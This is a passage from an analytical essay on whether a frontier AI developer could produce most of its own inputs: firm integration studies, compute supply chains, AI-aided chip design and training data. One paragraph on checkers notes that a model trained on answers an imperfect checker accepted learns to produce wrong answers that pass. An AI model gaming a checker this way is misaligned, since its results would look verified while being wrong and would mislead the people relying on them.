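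Atalay and colleagues think that firms own chains they don't use because ownership mainly serves to transfer know-how, such as management, marketing skill and product designs. Their evidence comes from plants that changed owners. Before an acquisition, on average 17.4% of a plant's sales went to places that the new owner served but the old owner did not. Afterwards the share was 20.1%, while the share going to places that only the old owner served fell from 14.5% to 11.0%. Acquired plants that became part of a chain also lost about 5% of their non-production workers relative to similar plants, as one might expect if a head office took over some of their tasks. Atalay and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial, which is fair, since a new owner may choose plants that already suit its existing customers.

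If they are right, the shipping data matter less for AI than they first seem to, because methods, software and trained models move within a firm without a shipment. The data show that owning a supplier is a poor sign that a firm supplies itself with goods, but they don't measure how much of their own know-how firms produce. The data could also miss firms that carry out several stages of production in one building. Atalay and colleagues checked for this by comparing what plants buy, and found that integrated and unintegrated plants in the same industry use similar materials.

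Trade inside multinational companies follows the same pattern. *Intrafirm Trade and Vertical Fragmentation in U.S. Multinational Corporations* (Ramondo, Rappoport and Ruhl, 2015) covers 4,901 foreign manufacturing affiliates of American companies in 2004. The median affiliate sold only 9% of its output within the corporation, shipped nothing to its American parent and received nothing from it. For the median corporation, internal sales were 6% of the total. These shares are low even though wages differ much more between countries than between American cities, which gives a company a reason to put each stage of production where it is cheapest. Parent and affiliate were often in industries where one typically supplies the other, but a stronger link between their industries did not predict more trade between them.

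The averages are higher than the medians because a few affiliates trade heavily within their corporation. Affiliates sold an average of 27% of their output inside the corporation, and the largest 5% by employment sold an average of 36%. About one in ten existed almost entirely to supply the rest of its company. These cases may be a better guide to a frontier developer than the median is, because a frontier developer is also large and unusual. But even these are mostly single, highly dependent units of corporations that buy widely from other firms.

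### Ford, SpaceX and BYD

Henry Ford came as close to self-sufficiency as any large manufacturer, but he still bought parts and materials from thousands of suppliers. His River Rouge works near Detroit, built up from 1917, had its own docks, power station, coke ovens, steel mill and glass plant, and employed around 100,000 people at its peak. Ford also owned mines, forests and a railway. In the 1920s he claimed that ore from his mines became a finished car in little more than three days, which saved him the cost of large stocks.

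Ford's least successful attempt to produce its own inputs was in rubber. It started a plantation in the Brazilian Amazon in the late 1920s, but leaf blight ruined the closely planted trees, and in 1945 Ford sold the plantation to the Brazilian government at a loss of about $20 million. Integration had also made the rest of the company harder to change. When Ford replaced the Model T in 1927, it stopped production for about half a year, and General Motors took the lead in the market. Ford sold its steel business in 1989. It still builds trucks at the Rouge site, but buys many of the parts from other firms.

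SpaceX brought rocket-making in-house because specialist suppliers were expensive and slow. It makes engines, structures and flight computers itself, and says these account for most of the rocket. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the Falcon 9 would have cost the agency about $4 billion under its traditional approach, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. Integration doesn't explain the whole difference, because the company also had a fixed-price contract, a simple design and decades of public rocket research to start from.

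A bought part that made up a trivial fraction of the rocket's cost caused one of SpaceX's worst failures. In June 2015 a Falcon 9 broke up on its way to the International Space Station, and SpaceX blamed a steel strut from an outside supplier that had failed at about a fifth of its rated load. NASA's review also faulted SpaceX for using an industrial-grade part there. SpaceX remains highly integrated and has become its own largest launch customer, with its Starlink satellites aboard about two thirds of its Falcon flights in 2024. This is at least partly the kind of self-supply Grace asks about, because each Starlink launch gives the rocket engineers flight experience and improves the network SpaceX sells.

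The Chinese carmaker BYD began in 1995 as a battery maker and later started producing motors, power electronics and some of its own chips. Analysts at the bank UBS took apart one of its Seal saloons in 2023 and estimated that BYD had made about three quarters of the parts. They put its cost advantage over established Western carmakers at around 25%, although cheap Chinese labour and suppliers account for some of that. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. It still buys steel, many of its advanced chips and most of its factory equipment.

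So heavy integration can succeed, and it seems to have worked well for SpaceX and BYD. But none of the three companies outgrew the rest of the world, and making most of a product's parts is far from making most of a company's inputs. BYD's cars do little to help its engineers design better batteries. The three are also famous for being extreme cases, and companies that tried the same approach and failed early are harder to find.

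### What autarky costs

Economists can estimate what a country would lose if it stopped trading. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare showed in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012) that several standard models of trade give the same answer:

loss of real income = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own producers. The trade elasticity, θ, is the percentage by which imports fall relative to domestic purchases when imports become 1% more expensive. If θ is high, domestic goods replace imports easily and the loss is small.

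In 2000, about 93% of US spending and 73% of Belgian spending went on domestic products. If the trade elasticity, θ, is 5, ending all foreign trade would reduce US income by 1.4% and Belgian income by 6.1%. Belgium would lose more because it makes less of what it uses. If θ is 10, the losses are roughly half as large. If θ is 1, they are 7% for the United States and 27% for Belgium.

The 6% estimate of Belgium's loss without trade is much lower than most people would expect because the formula compares two settled states, one with trade and one in which Belgium has already learned to make some version of everything it used to import. It leaves out the years in between, which Forethought's illustration of a sudden end to trade is meant to cover. The basic formula also holds technology fixed, so it omits the loss that concerns Hanson, which is that a closed country would fall further behind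 each year as others improved their methods.

The formula doesn't work for firms. If a carmaker produces 40% of its inputs and θ is 5, the formula gives a loss of only 17% from autarky, but the carmaker couldn't make any cars without steel or tyres. A country has workers and businesses in most industries that can expand when imports stop, whereas a firm has no one who has ever made most of what it buys.

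Averages can mislead even for a country. Suppose a country makes everything it buys except for one good, which accounts for 5% of its spending and 99% of which it imports. Its overall λ is about 0.95, so with θ at 5 the loss is about 1%. But this good may be much harder to replace than the average import. A version of the formula that treats each good separately, with θ at 1 for this one, gives a loss of 1 − 0.01^0.05, or about 21%. The loss approaches 100% as domestic production of the good approaches zero. Even this version assumes that other goods can partly replace the missing one, but a car needs tyres however many other parts are available.

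Yudkowsky made a similar point about machines that copy themselves. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still have to buy an expensive computer chip for each copy. It is almost independent when measured by parts, but its owner can build new factories only as fast as the chips arrive. An AI developer that did all its own research but bought its processors would be in the same position.

### Whether AI labour changes what is worth making

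A good objection to all this evidence is that every firm in it relied on human managers. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result on the market. Part of the cost of organising comes from managers' limited attention. Managers who already run an assembly line may run a steel mill badly, and skilled people take years to train. If Atalay and colleagues are right that much of what moves between the parts of an integrated firm is management, the scarcity of management limits how far the firm can expand.

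AI labour might relax that limit. A developer whose model could do the work of a good chip designer or purchasing manager could run thousands of copies, so starting a new department would require compute instead of years of recruitment. Ford's engineers knew cars but very little about rubber trees, and an AI that had read the literature on both would have started from a better position. This would make Yudkowsky's condition easier to meet, since the developer could apply its own improvements to work it used to buy from others.

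But the developer's suppliers can also use AI. A specialist that designs chips for fifty customers gains from the same model and keeps its experience and larger sales. AI may also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries, in which case firms would buy more of their inputs. When Overcoming Bias reposted parts of Hanson's essay in 2008, a commenter accepted that conditions would change but asked whether anyone knew in which direction.

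Making an input in-house makes sense mainly when the developer has better AI than its suppliers and the input is mostly thinking, as with software, recruitment and legal work. A chip factory doesn't qualify, because even thousands of AI engineers would still need machines, materials and enough sales to pay for the building. A developer could gain an advantage by withholding its best model from suppliers, but it would lose revenue and slow improvements in the inputs it still had to buy.

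If AI were leading firms to make more of their own inputs, purchased services should fall as a share of costs at the firms that use AI most, while their output stays the same or grows. Measuring purchases as a share of sales is less reliable, because a firm that raises its prices appears more self-reliant even if it makes no more of its own inputs. A frontier developer that cancels a software subscription and writes a replacement with its own model becomes more self-reliant, whereas an ordinary company that does the same with a rented model has only switched suppliers.

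Inputs that once required a specialist firm would provide stronger evidence. If several developers began making them at competitive cost, without hiring the specialist's staff or buying the company, and their products kept improving as fast as the specialist's, that would be hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim about the thousands of small insights. If developers used AI heavily for years and still bought the same things from the same suppliers, his account would look more plausible.

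## Compute: chips, factories, data centres and power

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, depend on the same few compute suppliers as they did before those models could write useful code. None of them manufactures the chips its models run on. Google designs most of its own processors and owns the data centres they run in, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies.

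### From the data centre down to the lithography machine

A large AI data centre consists of halls of server racks, plus cooling and electrical equipment. Builders describe its size by the power it can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Quartz (2026), citing Epoch AI, expected the first five sites of that size to open during 2026, each run by a different company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta run large cloud businesses that rent capacity to others.

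The chip designer decides how many arithmetic units a processor has, how they connect and where each block of circuitry goes. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and chips from Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. Google's are called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's main line is Trainium. Even Google doesn't do all of the design work itself. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn Google's plans into a design that a factory can make, and the whole industry relies on design software from a few specialists such as Synopsys and Cadence.

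A factory then prints the design, layer by layer, onto discs of silicon called wafers. For leading AI chips, the factory nearly always belongs to TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* traces the main processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to two families of TSMC processes. Samsung and Intel can make comparable chips but have far fewer outside customers for them. TSMC earned around 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips was even higher.

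TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which puts memory right beside the processor so that the processor doesn't spend much of its time waiting for data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. It has become the most expensive part of the chip to produce. Epoch AI found that its share of the four big designers' spending on components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

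TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Each machine produces the ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and directs it with mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Each machine costs roughly $200 million, and ASML sold 44 in 2024. The supply of electricity is much less concentrated, since thousands of companies generate it, but a data centre can use only the power that reaches its site.

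A few organisations therefore already outproduce the rest of the world in one layer of the supply chain. Nvidia does so in AI chip design, TSMC does so in advanced fabrication, and ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. None of them is a frontier developer or could make a working AI chip alone.

### What the developers make, own and rent

To compare different chips, Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia processor from 2022, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many arithmetic operations per second counts as 2.3 of them. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 4 million of them in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at 2 million H100-equivalents.

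Google uses these chips for its own models and has also begun selling TPU systems to other companies. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* names Meta as a customer, along with Anthropic, which wanted at least a million TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported that Anthropic has also arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Anthropic's other main supplier is Amazon, which consults Anthropic's engineers about future Trainium chips. This gives Anthropic some influence over an input it doesn't make.

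In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX. Two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, Google and SpaceXAI, also compete with it. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

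OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, but has also designed a chip with Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026 that Broadcom had started shipping the first generation, so nearly all of OpenAI's compute must still come from chips that other companies designed. Custom chips could become a much larger share, because Broadcom has also partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

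Meta owns large data centres and has its own chip programme, but it makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, as Epoch AI notes. It buys most of its processors and has recently begun renting cloud capacity. Before the merger, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, although outside investors own part of some of its sites. It mostly uses Nvidia chips.

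Musk's companies also plan to make chips. Tesla designs processors for its cars and robots, and in 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make them in Texas. That November, Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company would probably have to build an enormous chip factory, a "terafab", because its suppliers could not expand fast enough. In March 2026 he presented the factory as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX in Austin. If the factory succeeded, a frontier AI developer would for the first time belong to a group that makes its own advanced chips.

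| Layer | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | owns most | rents most | rents most | owns most, rents some | owns most, rents some out |
| Chip design | designs most of its chips, with Broadcom | uses others' designs | has its first chip, with Broadcom; otherwise uses others' designs | designs some, buys most | buys |
| Fabrication, packaging and memory | buys | pays for them through rent | pays for them mostly through rent | buys | buys, but plans a factory |
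| Lithography machines | none | none | none | none | none |
| Electricity | buys most | pays for it mostly through rent | pays for it mostly through rent | buys most | buys some, generates some on site |

### Shares of the world's compute

Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else. Much of that is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business and some of the rest runs advertising and search. The compute a developer uses is therefore a better guide to its position than the compute its parent company owns.

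Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column shows each estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for the chips then in operation worldwide.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world |
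|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The figure for OpenAI is one of the more reliable ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power that different chip models draw and a guess at the mix. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are less reliable. Epoch AI estimates the parent company's chips from suppliers' revenue, analysts' reports and capital spending, then assumes what share the AI laboratory gets. The intervals come from simulations that combine these uncertain steps, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that some of the inputs are guesswork.

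The world total is also uncertain, because chips take time to install. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The H100-equivalent is also a crude unit, since it counts peak arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, no developer comes close to half of the world's compute. DeepMind would have had 21% at the top of its interval and with the smallest world total. On the central figures, if nobody else had expanded, OpenAI would have needed about eight times as much compute to match everyone else combined, and Google as a whole would have needed to triple what it owned.

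A developer could still come to hold more than half of the world's compute if its stock grew faster than the world's. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates OpenAI's share would grow by a third each year and pass half in early 2031. If the world's stock grew only 2.5 times a year, which is about how fast Epoch AI finds quarterly additions are growing, OpenAI's share would pass half in early 2029.

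Those dates are probably too early. At most one developer can hold half, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can't grow much faster than the supply. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Quadrupling compute every year from there would require spending to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

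Countries are much closer to dominance than companies are. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined share of the United States and China at about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies own only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute, so most of that 90% belongs to the United States. But American data centres use chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

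### What a developer supplies in a gigawatt

Custom chips are the main way a developer supplies some of its own compute. How much they add depends on the design's share of a data centre's cost. The financial analysis firm Bernstein Research estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $35 billion, of which 39%, or about $13.7 billion, goes on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells (reported in Techflie 2025). Power and cooling equipment takes close to another third, according to an article on the same analysis, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

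Epoch AI's figures for the B200 make it possible to divide the cost of the processors further. At that chip's gross margin of 80%, $13.7 billion worth of processors costs about $2.7 billion to make, with half going on memory and a little under a third on TSMC's work. Applying the same proportions to the whole gigawatt gives this rough breakdown:

| Layer | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
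| Nvidia's gross profit, which pays for chip design | $10.9 billion | 31% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $1.4 billion | 4% |
| Fabrication and packaging | $0.9 billion | 2% |
| Other chip parts and assembly | $0.5 billion | 1% |
| Power and cooling equipment | $11.5 billion | 33% |
| Networking, other server hardware, storage and the building | $9.8 billion | 28% |

Bernstein's own figures for foundries and memory makers are about $1 billion to $1.2 billion each. The split is slightly different, but the total is about the same.

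A developer that buys Nvidia's chips supplies almost nothing in this table, even if it owns the finished building. If it instead designed an equally good chip and paid a partner such as Broadcom twice the production cost to deliver it, the processors would cost $5.5 billion rather than $13.7 billion. Its design work would replace $8.2 billion of purchases, or 23% of the data centre's original cost.

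Its engineers cost much less than that. If the design programme costs $1 billion a year and the developer installs two gigawatts a year, design costs $0.5 billion per gigawatt. At cost, the design work is therefore about 2% of the new, lower total, compared with 23% of the data centre at Nvidia's prices. The programme's budget and the partner's margin are assumptions, but the gap would remain large under any plausible values.

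Chip prices suggest that the saving is real. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000 and Google's TPU v6e at about $4,300. The TPU has about 93% of the H100's processing capacity, so it costs less than a fifth as much per unit of compute. However, the H100 was an older design, and peak arithmetic speed can overstate the performance of a chip with slower memory.

Neither percentage fully captures how chip design contributes to further progress. If a developer's engineers get 10% more work out of each chip at the same cost and power, every data centre that uses the chip delivers 10% more compute. The engineers' salaries would be a poor measure of that improvement's value. But a better design doesn't increase the number of chips that TSMC can make.

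Besides designing chips, Google develops its own servers, networks and buildings. Suppose that a third of the last row in the table is its own work, which is probably generous because much of that row is cables, ordinary processors and concrete. Adding this to chip design at Nvidia's prices brings Google's contribution to about a third of the total. Google, the most self-reliant frontier developer, would still get most of its compute from others, even with its own work valued at the higher price.

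### Memory, factories and electricity

The cheapest layers to buy can be the hardest to expand. Epoch AI concluded from the share of world supply used by the big chip designers that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that these designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

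High-bandwidth memory, the kind AI chips use, takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for everything else. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already reserved all of its output for 2026. The shortage affects developers even if they design their own chips, because TPUs need the same kind of memory as Nvidia processors. Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as new AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

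A new leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion and takes about four or five years to bring into production outside Taiwan. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It later planned three factories on the site for about $65 billion in total. A newcomer needs at least as long. Rapidus, which Japan's government helped to set up in 2022, hopes to mass-produce advanced chips in 2027 with technology from IBM. It expects to need about 5 trillion yen, or more than $30 billion.

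Frontier developers could probably raise that much. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would pay for two factories like those in Arizona. Manufacturing experience is harder to acquire than money. A modern process has more than a thousand steps, and a small error rate at each can ruin most of the chips on a wafer. Intel has made processors for over fifty years and still fell behind TSMC. If Musk's factory in Austin took as long as TSMC's first Arizona plant, it would start volume production in late 2030, and it would still need ASML's machines.

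Power has become a limit even though electricity is a small part of the cost. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn puts the construction cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion and the annual electricity bill at about $1.3 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The hardware loses about six times the electricity bill in value each year, so an owner would much rather pay double for electricity than leave the chips idle for a few months.

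Even a company with enough money can't always get power for a new data centre. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his problem was now a lack of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than a lack of chips. New transmission lines and substations often take several years, and the three main manufacturers of large gas turbines have orders stretching towards the end of the decade.

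Some developers have responded by supplying more of their own power. xAI installed gas turbines beside its data centres in Memphis, which is one reason it could build so quickly, and it aimed to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt within twelve months. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy the energy developer Intersect for $4.75 billion. These companies still buy the turbines, solar panels and fuel, so they have only changed which suppliers they depend on. The change may still be worthwhile if the new suppliers can deliver sooner.

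### What AI contributes to chip design

A developer could produce a larger share of its own compute if AI helped to design its chips. The best-known attempt is in placement, which means deciding where the large blocks of circuitry go. A poor layout makes the wires between blocks longer, so the chip is slower and uses more power. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could take under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months. The network learned by trial and error, placing one block at a time and receiving a score for the finished layout.

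Google later named the system AlphaChip and published results for three generations of TPU. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Shorter wires are useful, but a 6% reduction in some blocks doesn't make the chip 6% faster.

Other researchers dispute whether the method is better than older software. A team at the University of California, San Diego, that included the chip-design specialist Andrew Kahng rebuilt it and reported in 2023 that it usually did worse than a commercial tool. The team also found that it often did worse than simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google's researchers replied that the team had not first trained the network on other chips, had given it much less computing power,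 and had tested it on older types of chip. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024. Igor Markov, a critic who works for Synopsys, still considers the evidence inadequate.

Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it helpful. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Google compared AlphaChip with human experts, while the critics compared it with other software. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on TPUs without Google's confidential designs.

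Most other reported gains also come from companies with something to sell. Nvidia's researchers trained a network to design adders, the circuits that add numbers, and one was 25% smaller than the version standard software produced, and just as fast. Nvidia used almost 13,000 copies of such circuits in the generation of chips that includes the H100. Synopsys has claimed that its AI tools more than tripled productivity for some customers. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, has simplified a circuit for a future TPU.

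OpenAI offers the most direct example of a developer using its own models to make an input. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2025 that the company had used its models to find ways to make parts of its Broadcom chip considerably smaller. He added that human experts would have found the same improvements, but perhaps a month later. The contribution to self-supply is real but modest, because a new chip takes two or three years to go from first plans to volume production.

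AI may shorten that time further as models take over testing and verification, which make up much of a chip team's work. But wafers for an advanced chip spend several months in the factory, and the developer then needs enough of the new chips to replace a meaningful part of its existing stock. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI during those months, so a rival developer that buys Nvidia's next processor may gain as much.

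## Data: text, human feedback and model-made examples

Developers can make data without a factory, so it ought to be easier than chips to produce in-house. The leading closed developers disclose very little, so it is hard to find out how much they produce. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors' work, conversations from users who allowed it, and data the company generated itself, but gives no amounts. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, checked what several developers had published and found no explicit description of the training text for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. Most of the detailed figures come from open projects, whose models are behind the frontier and may use a different mixture of data.

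### Text that other people wrote

Nearly all of a model's training text is used in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. The corpus behind OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has around 3 trillion tokens. *Facts Fade Fast* reports that 81% of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13% from the code-sharing site GitHub, 3% from Reddit, 2% from scientific papers and 0.1% from Wikipedia.

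*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, whose staff sorted 6.75 trillion tokens of web text by quality. No developer could have written that much text itself. One person writing 1,000 words every working day would need about 20 million years, and at a salary of $50,000 a year the work would cost about $1 trillion. Most of the people who wrote the text received nothing from AI developers.

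Developers pay for some text. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. A developer usually keeps the text it already has, even if publishers refuse to sell it future articles.

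### Ratings, demonstrations and users' conversations

After pretraining, developers teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This stage, called post-training, takes far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the amounts for two open models: 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 (0.3% of its total) and 45 billion for Olmo 3 (0.7%).

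Those tokens matter much more than their number suggests. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank answers that its models had written. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that this second model scored highly. The training sets contained about 13,000 prompts with written answers and 33,000 with ranked answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, even though it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Outsiders did most of this work, but OpenAI's own staff could have done it if the company had been willing to spend their time on it.

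Users' conversations are different because a developer can't get them without users. OpenAI trains on conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and Anthropic began asking its consumer users for permission to train on theirs in August 2025. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If the average message has 100 tokens, that is around 90 trillion tokens a year, or about four times the corpus behind most of the K2-Horizon models. Much of this text must be repetitive or too private to use.

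People's reactions are probably more useful than their prompts. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrained its autocomplete model in 2025 on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The programmers supplied the judgments, but they would not have made them without the product. A better product attracts more users, who produce more of this data, and rivals can't download it.

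### How much of the text models write

In some open projects, models now write nearly half the pretraining text, or more. Usually, a model turns a good web page into a lesson, a dialogue or a set of questions and answers. Software removes broken or repetitive results, and the rest go into the training set alongside the original page.

*K2-Horizon* puts the model-written part at about 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. The real total is probably higher. The categories filled mainly by the project's own pipelines already make up about 45% of the mixture, and about three quarters of the tokens from Nvidia's web datasets are also rephrasings, translations or question-and-answer pairs.

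*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share for a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee. Another company, DatologyAI, prepared all 20 trillion tokens of the model's pretraining data and generated more than 8 trillion of them. The Korean project *KORMo* (2025) took 1 trillion of its roughly 3.5 trillion tokens from a set that Nvidia produced with a small Mistral model. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, reports the highest share, with models writing essentially all of a corpus called SYNTH.

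| Training data | Tokens | Share that models wrote or rewrote | Where the writing came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (four of six models) | 22 trillion | about 45%, probably more | mostly models from Alibaba and OpenAI |
| Trinity Large | 20 trillion | over 40% | DatologyAI |
| KORMo | 3.5 trillion | at least 29% | a Mistral model, run by Nvidia |
| SYNTH | 80 billion | nearly all | PleIAs, with adapted versions of other companies' models |

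In all four cases, most of the model-written text (synthetic data) depends on another company's models or services. The share of synthetic data is therefore a poor measure of how much of its own data a developer produces. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes new synthetic data from both the Korean developer's own models and stronger open ones. Nvidia also gives away large training sets, and they make up about 70% of the pretraining corpus in *Motif 3* (2026). Developers that use them depend on Nvidia for much of their data as well as for chips.

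Some developers are more cautious. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, from which the Chinese developer DeepSeek removed mass-produced web text to lower the risk of model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) treats the output of weaker models as a hidden form of duplication and also filters it out. Neither policy rules out training on text from DeepSeek's own best models.

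A frontier developer has strong models of its own and doesn't need to borrow weaker ones, so it could produce a much larger share of such text itself than these projects did, but nobody outside the company can check. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and compute. That would help, but it would not show who wrote the data.

### Why a checker adds information

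Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 20% of the time and writes ten attempts at each problem. If its developer trains it on all of them, four fifths of the examples are wrong, and the training mostly reinforces what the model already does. If the developer runs every attempt through a test suite and keeps only those that pass, all the examples are right, provided the tests are perfect, and 89% of the problems have at least one correct attempt. The tests add information the model lacked about which of its attempts worked.

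The checker has to be especially reliable when problems are hard. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also 10% of wrong ones. When the model is right 20% of the time, 71% of the accepted attempts are correct. When it is right only 1% of the time, 9% are correct. Training on these would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, are close to perfect checkers because they accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on tens of millions of problems in Lean, which a model had translated from about a million problems written by people. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct for the translated statement, even if the translation misstates the original problem.

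Developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. People had written the problems and their answers, but the model produced all the reasoning.

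In board games, a developer can train a model without any outside data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with only the rules of Go and learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, but it can't determine whether a legal argument is persuasive or a drug will work. For such questions a developer needs experts, experiments or another model's assessment.

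One model's judgement of another's answers can be a weak check. For *K2-Horizon*, one copy of a model tutored another through 3.6 million hard mathematics problems. The tutor accepted the first attempt in roughly 50 to 80% of dialogues. When the tutor spent less effort on reasoning, the dialogues became longer. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the tutor may have failed to recognise correct answers, rather than the student making more mistakes.

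### What unchecked text can do

Most of the synthetic text in *K2-Horizon* is unchecked. *K2-Horizon* justifies this on the grounds that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and discarding it would lose those steps and make the data less varied. The new models do well in mathematics, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't show that filtering would have been worse. Other companies' models also wrote the synthetic text, so even unchecked output could teach the new models things they did not know.

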